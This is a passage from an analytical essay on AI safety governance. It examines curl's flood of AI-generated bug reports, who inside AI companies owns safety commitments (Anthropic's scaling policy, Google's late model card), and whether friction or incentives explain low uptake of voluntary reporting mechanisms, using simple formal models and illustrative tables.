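The fabricated reports almost disappeared, but the total number of reports kept growing. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the share of confirmed flaws was back to its 2024 level or higher, and that nearly every report now involved AI. By May, curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024, according to a post that Willison quoted in *The pressure* (2026).

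Ending the bounty may have helped reduce the junk reports, but we can't tell from curl's experience by how much. AI tools improved in the same months, and developers of some thirty other open-source projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Curl's experience does show that people will send large numbers of reports without payment once reports take little effort to write. Some presumably want credit for a published flaw, and others may be trying out their tools.

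Accurate reports were a burden too. Stenberg argued in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the maintainers could not ignore them, because the flaws were real and users would suffer if they went unfixed. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced the closure in July, which was meant to let the team rest. In October the team decided to handle all but the most serious flaws in public, where more people could help. Stenberg acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws.

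When Anthropic's scanner, which looks for flaws in important open-source software, checked curl, AI did most of the searching and writing, but people still had to decide which findings mattered. The curl project had asked for the scan, and the findings came with tests to reproduce them and often a suggested repair. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the scan reported 45 findings as security flaws. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs that were still worth fixing. Stenberg called one finding completely wrong because the suggested repair would have created the weakness that the finding described.

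Other programmes struggled too. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in shared software, stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. It had spent 80 per cent of its money on finding flaws and 20 per cent on fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, and HackerOne said this balance had to change. Leong (2026) writes in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* that a flood of AI-written reports to Apple hid a serious flaw in its Mac software.

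### How a hurdle can let more good reports through

When reviewers have more reports than they can read, each worthless report takes time from a useful one. If they read reports in no particular order, the number of useful reports they reach is

**K × V / (V + W)**

where *K* is the number they can read, *V* is the number of valuable reports and *W* is the number of worthless ones. Suppose a team can read 20 reports a week and receives 100, of which 10 are valuable. On average it reaches two of the valuable ones. Now the company adds a requirement that deters 90 per cent of the worthless reports and 20 per cent of the valuable ones. Seventeen reports arrive, the team reads them all, and it reaches eight valuable ones. Doubling the number of reviewers instead would have brought the figure only to four.

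The same requirement does harm when the team isn't overloaded. If 10 valuable and 10 worthless reports arrived each week, the team could read all 20, and the requirement would only make it miss two of the valuable ones. A company that gets few reports about its AI models therefore has little to gain from copying the defences of a programme that gets more than it can read.

A hurdle also has to be easier to clear for people with something real to report. Closing Social Security offices did not meet this condition, because travelling and queueing were no easier for people with a good claim. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, which is easier to produce for someone who has found a genuine flaw than for someone who has made one up. It also gives merchandise instead of money for minor findings, which reduces the incentive to submit many of them.

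But this advantage is shrinking. Stenberg noted that producing a demonstration used to be complicated for reporters and now takes "a prompt or two". AI can demonstrate a real but trivial flaw as easily as a serious one, so requiring a demonstration screens out fabricated flaws better than trivial ones.

HackerOne has added several other filters. Customers can set a minimum accuracy record for people who submit reports, and HackerOne now checks the identity of anyone who wants to report to a paid programme. Its AI agents handle close to half of all reports, closing clear duplicates, spam and other reports that need no action. If the reporter comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. According to Lee, 92 per cent of new critical reports in October were validated within 24 hours, despite near-record volume. Lee is an executive at HackerOne, which sells this service, but the figures suggest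 that a well-funded programme can keep up with reports while staying open to new ones.

Some of these filters would harm AI safety. Filtering by past accuracy favours professionals over people like the health app user, who has no record. When GitHub closes a report that its rules exclude, the sender's reputation on HackerOne can suffer, so people can be penalised for misreading the scope. Identity checks conflict with the anonymous reporting that Longpre and Appel want for people who fear retaliation. HackerOne avoids part of this conflict by leaving unpaid programmes open to everyone. An AI developer could likewise offer an open, unpaid channel for people who notice something dangerous and apply stricter checks to those who want a reward.

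Large AI developers can also review bug reports more easily than curl can. The seven curl maintainers cannot hire people to handle ten reports a day, but a company that offers $172,000 for one flaw can pay for reviewers and has its own models to help them. If reports about its chatbot go unanswered for months, a lack of money is probably not the reason.

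## Does it matter who inside the company is in charge?

Executives sign commitments, but the engineers, lawyers and product managers who have to carry them out usually have other targets to meet. Putting someone in charge seems to help when the goal is clear and senior managers support it. In the best inside account, Anthropic credits a responsible officer and a public goal with keeping one difficult project moving. The same arrangement achieved less when the goals were vague or out of reach. Staff at other companies describe having a duty to act but no power to make anyone else act.

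### How a promise gets lost

Suppose a company promises to publish a safety report with each new model. When the next model is nearly ready, the evaluation team has the test results, the communications team is writing the announcement and the lawyers are waiting for a draft. Nobody refuses to write the report, but the company hasn't assigned anyone to do it, so the model comes out without one.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people who worked on fairness and accountability in AI at 19 organisations. One said that new issues ran into the question "Whose job is this?" Eleven of them volunteered for this work outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

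Sharing the job among several people can also go wrong, because each may leave it to the others. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of *n* people gains *b* if somebody does the job, and that whoever does it pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A sole owner always does it. If several people decide separately, they settle into a balance in which acting and waiting look equally good to each of them. That happens when the chance that none of the others acts is *c/b*. The chance that nobody at all acts is then

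**(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))**

If the effort of doing the job is a quarter of the benefit, the job goes undone 6 per cent of the time when two people share responsibility for it and 18 per cent when five do. Colleagues who talk to each other can do better than this, so the job is most likely to go undone when the people responsible work in different departments.

An owner may also lack authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. The interviewees' coworkers were usually friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set the launch dates. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. In an earlier survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80 per cent of algorithm auditors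 had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Some of these staff tried to make their automated tools as easy as possible to use, so that product teams would accept them. An easier tool reduces the work of running a check, but it doesn't help much if acting on the result would delay the launch.

Finally, the people in charge sometimes leave. The companies reorganised so often that ethics staff lost the contacts they depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. Another interviewee had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to end up as an unprotected whistle-blower. xAI may be a more recent example, if nobody was left there to answer the safety survey.

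These interviews took place before most of today's commitments existed, and conditions have improved since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work. Since 2023, more companies have created specialised roles and routine procedures, and some staff now have performance targets that include documentation. But more than 120 of the studies report that companies often give the work low priority, and recent ones still report that it is unclear who is responsible for writing documentation.

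Most of this evidence comes from staff who agreed to talk about their own jobs, and it concerns fairness and transparency more than dangerous capabilities. Staff whose recommendations were rejected may also underrate the reasons for rejecting them. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, so the research describes the problem much better than it measures how much appointing someone to take charge would change.

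### Keeping a project moving at Anthropic

In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky published a long account of Anthropic's experience. He had led the latest rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and he advises the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with it.

Under the policy, Anthropic set out to make its models resist jailbreaks that could help a novice produce chemical or biological weapons. It relied heavily on classifiers, AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Engineers had to build these into live products, keep them fast and cheap, and update them as the products changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and worked with partner companies to have them run the same checks.

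The people involved had different managers, priorities and ideas of what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the policy, only some of them would have treated the work as important, which would have left the defences weak. For example, if six separate tasks must all succeed and each has a 90 per cent chance, the whole project succeeds 53 per cent of the time. If a coordinator raises each chance by only eight percentage points, to 98 per cent, the project succeeds 89 per cent of the time.

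The officer met regularly with people from many departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the defences. The public goal also helped. Everyone knew that the leadership had declared it, so anyone who put it at risk could expect objections and perhaps a complaint to senior managers. Anthropic also published a report explaining its safeguards. When someone later proposed a change, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This small friction protected the commitment, because weakening the safeguards took more effort than leaving them alone.

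Karnofsky works for Anthropic and was defending a policy he helped write, so he had reasons to describe the project favourably. But he admitted he was unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort, and he was frank about what went less well. His account covers three goals under the same policy.

| Goal | How clear and achievable it was | Result, according to Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons | Clear, ambitious and achievable | Stronger defences than the company would otherwise have built |
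| Protect model weights from theft | Staff disagreed about which attackers the goal covered | More effort on security, but perhaps too little on routine protections |
| Prepare for attackers backed by governments | Out of reach in the expected time without something like a pause | Little urgency, and a choice between long shots and gradual improvement |

The company had a responsible officer in place for all three goals, so the officer alone can't explain why the first went better. Karnofsky thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. But the third goal was also by far the most expensive for the business, and its cost may explain the lack of urgency just as well as its difficulty does.

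### Missed steps and late documents

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four requirements that it did not fully meet in the policy's first year, up to October 2024. The table adds a later lapse at Anthropic and one at Google, and gives the explanation that best fits each lapse.

| What happened | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late | Time pressure |
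| Anthropic left basic techniques out of some evaluations | Unclear ownership |
| Anthropic replaced the test tasks named in its policy without changing the policy | Ambiguous wording, which nobody had settled |
| Anthropic did not design one group of evaluations to provide the required safety margin | A promise that its methods could not meet |
| Anthropic did not fully define the warning signs it had promised for its next danger level | Choice |
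| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card | Choice |

The three-day delay is trivial in itself. Anthropic said its teams used the time to improve their methods, and it then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so they would not have to rush. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also means fewer of them.

The missing techniques are the clearest example of routine work being overlooked. They included asking the model to reason step by step, and letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Both are well known and take little work compared with designing an evaluation, so it seems unlikely that anyone left them out on purpose. Most likely, nobody was checking the evaluations against a list. Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps systematically, and concluded that it needed a better process for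 monitoring its own compliance.

Naming an owner had not prevented this. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy, from 2023, already promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. One person can be responsible for an entire policy without knowing whether each team has followed every step.

The owner also has to make sure staff know the current promise. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some changes were minor clarifications, but an engineer working from an old copy would not know that.

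Anthropic chose which lapses to disclose and judged that all four posed minimal risk. The journalism site Obsolete reported another in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. According to the article, Anthropic promised in 2023 that before training models at one danger level, it would define the capabilities that marked the next level and tests to give early warning of them. A later version of the policy described the capabilities but not the detailed tests.

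Designing those tests would have been real safety work rather than routine paperwork. Anthropic told Obsolete that it has a defined process for revising the policy, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The omission therefore looks like a choice. This process also puts the officer in the awkward position of both ensuring that Anthropic keeps its promises and proposing changes to them.

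Google's late documents look even more deliberate. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, despite its promises to the US government and at an international summit. Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. The card said that a detailed technical report would follow only after the Gemini 2.5 series became generally available, so Google had not forgotten the report.

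A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". The White House commitment to publish reports set no deadline, but a report that comes out months after a model's release is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on the model in the meantime.

A smaller omission is harder to classify. According to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, the first model card did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. Whoever drafted the card may simply have left the sentence out. Oversight is a less likely explanation for Google continuing not to name the testers, because journalists had been asking and Google could have answered in one line. In August, after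 British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust, the company confirmed in a statement quoted by Fortune that the UK's AI Security Institute was among the testers.

### Can companies say who is accountable?

Published safety frameworks seldom name the person responsible for a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Microsoft's framework explicitly designates risk owners, who are senior executives. Only Anthropic's describes a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk ownership.

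The companies did much better at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent. They therefore describe the launch decision more clearly than the months of routine work before and after it, when small tasks are most likely to be missed.

A company can have someone in charge of a commitment without mentioning that person in its framework. Google DeepMind scored only 12 per cent on governance and Cohere 7 per cent, the lowest score, yet Google and Cohere have both filed Hiroshima reports, so someone at each company evidently had the job. Answering the questionnaire even helped some Japanese participants settle who was responsible for what.

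Interviews in other industries support the same conclusion as the frameworks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* draws on conversations with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and senior executives in fields such as finance and health care, and lists an "accountability gap" as one of three recurring obstacles. The interviewers also found that some organisations had no real intention of following their own frameworks, which existed to protect their reputation. Naming an owner would close the accountability gap, but it wouldn't make those organisations follow their frameworks.

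Even when every company has someone in charge, a task that involves two companies can be left undone by both, as with fixing the flaw in the health app's chatbot. Deng and colleagues describe how a model's developer may lack data about its use, while the maker of an app built on it may not know how the model was designed.

### Privacy officers and tax preparers

Companies faced a similar problem with privacy. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose research Rakova and colleagues summarise, concluded that a company needs regular attention from the board and expertise inside the business units, as well as a privacy professional who works across departments. A 1999 study of ethics programmes at America's thousand largest companies, also cited by Rakova and colleagues, found that central principles had to become part of how ordinary managers worked.

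Bamberger and Mulligan also found that vague rules can help. When a company could not tell exactly what outsiders expected, it relied more on its privacy professionals' judgement, which gave those professionals more power. Car manufacturers, by contrast, used vague reporting rules to avoid disclosing defects. Ambiguity may therefore help a strong owner inside the company who wants to do more than the minimum, but give a company without such an owner an excuse to do less.

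The best causal evidence is Zwick's finding that small firms became more likely to claim tax refunds after moving to a more sophisticated preparer. But those preparers brought expertise as well as a clearer assignment of responsibility. An AI company's safety officer also needs more authority than a tax preparer, because the officer often has to ask colleagues for something that costs the company money.

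### An owner as cover

Critics of corporate ethics programmes suspect that companies appoint owners mainly for show. A salary costs far less than a delayed launch, and a company with a chief responsible AI officer can point to the title whenever someone asks about safety. Ali and colleagues borrow the phrase "ceremonial props" from organisational research for employees in these symbolic roles. Their interviewees said the arrangement also moves risk from the company to the individual, because a person who raises a problem just before a launch may damage their own career. Several said this risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

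The objection is persuasive for work that could delay a product or make it look bad. It is weaker for tasks that nobody opposes, such as updating a questionnaire, forwarding an outsider's report to the right engineer or noticing that an evaluation is due. A junior employee with a list and a calendar can do these tasks. In the simple model of uptake, an owner without power can raise *q*, the chance that someone takes up the occasion, but can do little when the company expects to lose by acting.

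Another reply is to give the owner real power. Participants in a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to have a final veto over an AI system. No officer described in the published frameworks clearly has that much authority. Anthropic's comes closest, and is responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions and ensuring that the policy has enough resources. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* could not establish whether the officer makes decisions or only advises on and challenges them.

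Other people can also check the owner's work. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's staff can report possible violations anonymously, and a third party reviews each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and the trust must approve the reviewer. These checks make it harder for an officer to ignore a missed step or for managers to hide one.

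Anthropic still has a conflict of interest because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports. Williams and Freund describe this as "grading its own homework". Karnofsky himself wrote that there was enormous pressure under the old policy to conclude that models were not yet dangerous enough to trigger expensive requirements, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

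Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, and require the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They consider such commitments a relatively small burden. Approving a model would take directors perhaps a few hours, but they could not later say that someone else had made the decision. A company that resisted board approval would probably be more worried about that responsibility than about the time.

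## Is friction the cause, or do companies lack a reason to take part?

An easier procedure helps only a company with a reason to use it. The main rival explanations for low uptake are that competitors gain when one company bears a cost alone, that written reports create legal exposure, that companies get credit for making promises rather than keeping them, and that some companies prefer a difficult process. The evidence favours these explanations for commitments that are expensive or embarrassing to keep. For inexpensive ones, the question is still open because nobody has run the fairly simple experiment that would answer it.

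### What each explanation predicts

A company that takes a costly safety step alone may lose business to rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers would each gain $3 million in public trust if both delayed a launch for outside testing, but that a developer that delayed alone would lose $7 million. If a developer that launched on time while the other delayed gained only $2 million, each would delay as long as the other did, so a reliable promise would be enough. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes stricter standards for safety research as this kind of coordination problem, in which the first to adopt them is at a disadvantage. If the developer that launched on time gained $10 million instead, each would be tempted to break the promise, and someone would have to enforce it.

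Legal exposure exists even without competitors and, as with incident reports, a shorter form does nothing to reduce it.

The idea that promises earn credit early comes from signalling theory. Outsiders can learn something about a company from its promise only if careless companies find the promise too expensive to make. Suppose joining a programme is worth $100,000 in reputation and requires an audit, which costs a careful company $50,000 and a careless one $500,000 because the careless one has more to repair. Only the careful company joins. If the organisers cut both costs by 90 per cent, both companies join, and outsiders can no longer use membership to tell the two apart.

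In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) argued that American regulators had made this mistake. The EPA advertised one waste-reduction programme as "free, voluntary, flexible", and companies could join by filling in a short online form, without having to spend anything afterwards. Another EPA programme gave its members posters, press release templates and draft letters of congratulation for state governors to sign, regardless of the members' results. An easier form can therefore bring in more members while making membership mean less.

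Companies may also prefer a weak or awkward process. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and judged that voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories had the weakest institutional design. Rost added that they are voluntary because the laboratories designed them that way. This is one analyst's rating, and a weak design does not prove that the laboratories had a bad motive.

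Anthropic's current safety policy shows how hard it is to identify a company's motives. It requires outside review of the company's risk reports only once its models are extremely capable. Karnofsky thought the requirement should ideally start somewhat earlier, and admitted that the drafters' shortage of time was part of the reason it didn't. He also wrote that it was hard to find expert reviewers without ties to Anthropic's staff, and that the company would have little recourse if a reviewer judged it unreasonably. The shortage of time and the difficulty of finding reviewers are frictions, but reluctance to give an outsider that much power is a reason to avoid review even when it is easy to arrange.

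The table shows what should happen under each explanation if someone changes only the form, only the reward or only the penalty.

| Explanation | Shorter form | Higher reward for each use | Penalty for not using the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Use rises | Little change, unless the reward makes someone take up the task | Use rises, and the company simplifies its own procedure |
| Competition | Little change | Use rises only if the reward covers the lost business | Use rises most if rivals face the same penalty |
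| Legal exposure | Little change | Use rises only if the reward exceeds the expected legal cost | Use rises if silence becomes riskier than reporting |
| Credit for promising | More signatures, little more use | Use rises if the reward depends on proof of use | Fewer signatures, but more use by those who sign |
| Deliberate difficulty | The company ignores the easier form or adds another obstacle | Use rises if the reward exceeds the value of staying silent | The company quickly simplifies the process or does the bare minimum |

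Penalizing companies for not taking part would raise participation whether the cause was friction or almost anything else, so a rise after a new law is little evidence of why they stayed out before. Shortening a form is a much better test of whether friction is the cause. When the OECD made its questionnaire easier, participation among frontier developers hardly changed. That is evidence against friction as the cause in their case, but the OECD changed several other things at the same time.

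### Why companies report their own pollution

The EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, resembles a voluntary scheme for reporting AI incidents. A company pays a smaller penalty if it finds, discloses and corrects its own violations of environmental law. The discount applies to the part of the fine that reflects how serious the offence was, not the part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the law.

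In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced one of several enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Neither condition reduced the work of disclosing. However, regulators don't choose their targets at random, so the facilities they had recently inspected may have had more violations to disclose.

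*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (2006), by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to use the policy. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used the policy and that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, so the comparison companies had probably faced more inspections than most, which would hide an effect.

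The 2006 comparison also showed that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that companies tended to use it to disclose failures to file reports rather than more serious emissions or permit violations. The size difference fits the friction account, since large companies have lawyers to handle a disclosure, although they also have more sites where something can go wrong. The preference for disclosing minor violations fits legal exposure better. The policy covers both missing reports and illegal discharges, but an illegal discharge is much more dangerous to admit.

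Disclosure is useful only if companies then behave better. Toffel and Short found that, among facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, those that committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but there was no sign of either among those with poor records.

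Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which facilities followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities did so more often when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and also when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities that had often broken the rules before were significantly less likely to follow through.

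Close attention to competitors may help because it reduces the disadvantage of acting alone. The result on threats is a warning for AI policy because government pressure seems to have done more than easier procedures to bring developers into testing in 2026. Companies that agreed because they feared export controls may put less effort into testing than companies that agreed while a regulator was only watching.

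None of these studies changed the paperwork. They are good evidence that incentives matter, but they can't show that friction doesn't.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is the clearest case where friction was not the cause. Until February 2026, its policy committed the company to pausing if it could not make its next models safe enough. Anthropic then published a version that replaced hard commitments with public goals and separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

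The company had already built its defences against chemical and biological misuse without waiting for competitors and, by its own account, at a reasonable cost. It thought the safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The company was working under the same policy in both cases, so the difficulty and expense of keeping each promise can explain why it kept one and dropped the other, but paperwork cannot.

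Karnofsky gave two main reasons why a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. First, some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity and would not want to stop even if everyone else did. No voluntary agreement would be possible with them, so only a government could make them pause. Second, he doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic could no longer show that the risk from its models was low, but it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and he thought a company that stopped without such evidence would look deluded.

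Changing the policy took a year of drafting and debate, far more work than leaving it alone, but the old commitment might have stopped Anthropic's development for years.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but argued that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that many staff had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

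If so, Anthropic received some of the reward for its promise years before the promise could require any sacrifice, as the credit explanation predicts. This doesn't mean the company planned to break its word. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the previous version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones.

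Mowshowitz and Karnofsky disagree most about what should happen to a company that changes its mind. Mowshowitz regards public anger as the enforcement mechanism, since nothing else punishes a company for breaking a voluntary promise. Karnofsky wants critics to judge a revision on its merits rather than assume that loosening a commitment is bad. His approach would make it easier to correct a mistaken promise, but it would also reduce the penalty for breaking a promise, so outsiders would have less reason to believe the next one.

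Anthropic's account deserves some suspicion because it suits the company. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", but a company that only wanted to keep growing could have said the same. In either case, the company would have been responding to incentives, and a shorter form would not have saved the pause.

### Doing what shows

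A company can also take part fully on paper while doing little to reduce harm. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) call this proxy compliance and model mathematically how it could arise.

In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a customer who will buy it only if the vendor meets a minimum standard of openness to checking. The vendor decides how open to be and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can punish the vendor for harm only when there is usable evidence, which comes from the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring.

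The vendor meets the minimum standard exactly. More openness would cost money and make punishment likelier, without winning another sale. If changing supplier is expensive, the customer also has little reason to monitor, because it could do little with what it found. In the extreme case where the customer does not monitor at all, the vendor's effort to prevent harm is

**x = (F/k) × (p + a)**

Here *F* is the size of the penalty, *k* measures how quickly the cost of prevention rises, *p* is the chance that the required openness produces usable evidence, and *a* is the extra exposure from independent audits. In Burnat and Davidson's example, *F* and *k* are both 1, *p* is about 0.18, and an effort of 0.6 would prevent all harm. Without audits, the vendor makes less than a third of that effort. Setting *a* to 0.42 raises the effort to 0.6.

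When the customer does monitor but changing supplier is hard and there are no audits, the probability of harm is 37 per cent. Making it easier to switch lowers this to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero.

In this model, easier paperwork could persuade a vendor to enter a market it would otherwise avoid, but not to disclose more once there. Even if disclosure took no money or effort, the vendor would disclose only the minimum, because each further disclosure would still increase the chance of punishment.

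That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The model has one vendor, one round of decisions and no reputation to protect, and everyone knows how risky the system is. The customer cares only about a fixed minimum standard. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. They note that the record on the White House commitments is consistent with their result, but that record doesn't include any measure of harm, so it can't be used to test the central claim.

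### Where friction and incentives meet

A company can face both friction and weak incentives, and each changes how much the other matters. In the simple model of uptake, reducing the effort required changes a company's decision only when the benefit is close to that effort. Suppose three companies value filing a certain report at 2, 12 and 60 hours of staff time, and a better form cuts the work from 15 hours to 10. Only the middle company, which has a moderate reason to take part, starts filing.

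A penalty changes which companies start filing when the form gets easier. If not filing brings a penalty equivalent to 10 hours of work, the three companies value filing at 12, 22 and 70 hours. Two of them file the 15-hour report, and all three file the 10-hour one. Without the penalty, the most reluctant company would not file either version.

Penalties can also give companies a reason to remove friction. Suppose a company could use a mechanism 50 times a year but uses it only 5 times. A template would take 100 hours to prepare and save 10 hours per use. At 5 uses, it would save 50 hours a year, so nobody makes it. If a penalty makes the company use the mechanism every time, the template would save 500 hours a year and be worth making. An outsider who later saw an efficient procedure and frequent reports might think the procedure led to the reports, although the penalty produced both.

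Milder pressure may be enough for less demanding tasks. Karnofsky expects that embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews will keep Anthropic's staff working toward its new public goals. That seems plausible for writing a risk report every few months, but much less plausible for anything that would hold back a profitable model.

### Auditing a mechanism step by step

In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2020) proposed that companies and public bodies regularly list the frictions they impose, work out how much of a burden each one is, and decide which to reduce. For an AI commitment, the auditor would follow one real case from beginning to end and write down every form, approval and wait.

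The *standard cost model*, which governments use to estimate the burden of regulation, puts a price on the result:

**annual cost = time per use × hourly wage × number of uses per year**

The table applies it to incident reporting at an imaginary developer with 100 reportable events a year. All the figures are invented. The last column shows how many of the 100 events get through each step.

| Step | Who does it | Hours | Cost per hour | Cost | Events that get through |
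|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Engineer | 0.5 | $150 | $75 | 80 |
| Find out where to send it | Engineer | 1.5 | $150 | $225 | 50 |
| Write the report | Engineer | 2 | $150 | $300 | 45 |
| Check it for secrets | Security specialist | 1 | $200 | $200 | 42 |
| Review it for legal risk | Lawyer | 4 | $300 | $1,200 | 12 |
| Approve it | Executive | 0.5 | $500 | $250 | 10 |

The formula leaves out the cost of reports that fail before they are sent. A report that is sent takes 9.5 hours and costs $2,250. The company sends 10 a year, so the formula gives an annual cost of $22,500, which seems too small to be much of an obstacle. If the failed reports take as much time at each step as the successful ones, the company actually spends $102,900 a year, or more than $10,000 for each report it sends. If the process were so bad that nobody ever used it, the formula would give a cost of zero.

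The model also leaves out waiting time. A lawyer's four hours of work may be spread over three weeks, and for pre-deployment testing such a delay could cost far more than everyone's wages. A good audit would therefore record the dates each step began and ended, as well as the hours worked.

### Telling difficulty from unwillingness

Counting the reports lost at each step gives a first indication of why they are lost. In the example, 30 events are lost because nobody finds out where to report them, and another 30 are lost at legal review. A named contact could probably save many in the first group, but wouldn't help with reports that lawyers stop because they fear a lawsuit.

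If a named contact raised the share of reports that get past the search for a recipient from 63 to 95 per cent, the company would send 15 reports instead of 10. If legal protection instead raised the share that pass legal review from 29 to 90 per cent, the company would send about 32. With both changes, it would send about 48. Together the changes add 38 reports, compared with 27 if their separate gains are summed, because more reports reach legal review and a larger share of them pass.

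Drop-out counts can mislead, however. An engineer who expects the lawyers to block a report may never log the event, so an obstacle at the end of the process can look like carelessness at the start. It would help to record whether someone decided to stop a report or it lapsed, since a lapse suggests difficulty rather than unwillingness. Even then, a manager who dislikes reporting can let drafts lapse on purpose.

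A randomised trial would give firmer evidence of whether friction is the cause. Six months after the OECD's new questionnaire opened, 35 of the organisations that had pledged a report had not sent one. The OECD could randomly choose half of them and send each a draft filled in from its public documents, with the name of someone who would answer questions. The other half would get a blank form. Both groups would get the same reminder on the same day, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the draft or the reminder had made the difference.

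If the organisations with drafts reported much more often, the difficulty of reporting had been holding them back. If they ignored a nearly finished report, the work of writing it was not the problem, though internal approval might be. Organisers could learn more by also giving some organisations, again chosen at random, a stronger reason to take part, such as public recognition or protection from having the report used against them.

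| What raises reporting | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|
| The draft alone | Difficulty |
| The stronger reason alone | Unwillingness |
| Only the two together | Both, so that removing one leaves the other in the way |
| Neither | An obstacle that the trial did not touch, or a reason that was still too weak |

The main practical problem is that there are far too few frontier developers for a trial that compares them. If a quarter of the comparison group reported and the draft doubled that share, researchers would need nearly 60 organisations in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. A trial inside one company could randomise incidents instead, giving staff a pre-filled report for some and a blank one for others. Staff would learn from the pre-filled reports, so it would be safer to assign whole teams or months to one version.

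Most of the data needed to answer this question either don't exist or stay inside companies. There are no public figures on how many models developers could have submitted for testing, how many incidents they could have reported, how many reports they began and abandoned, how long legal review takes, or how often lawyers refuse approval. Companies have little reason to publish figures that might embarrass them, so an audit that relied on voluntary disclosure could have the same low uptake as the mechanisms it was meant to study.

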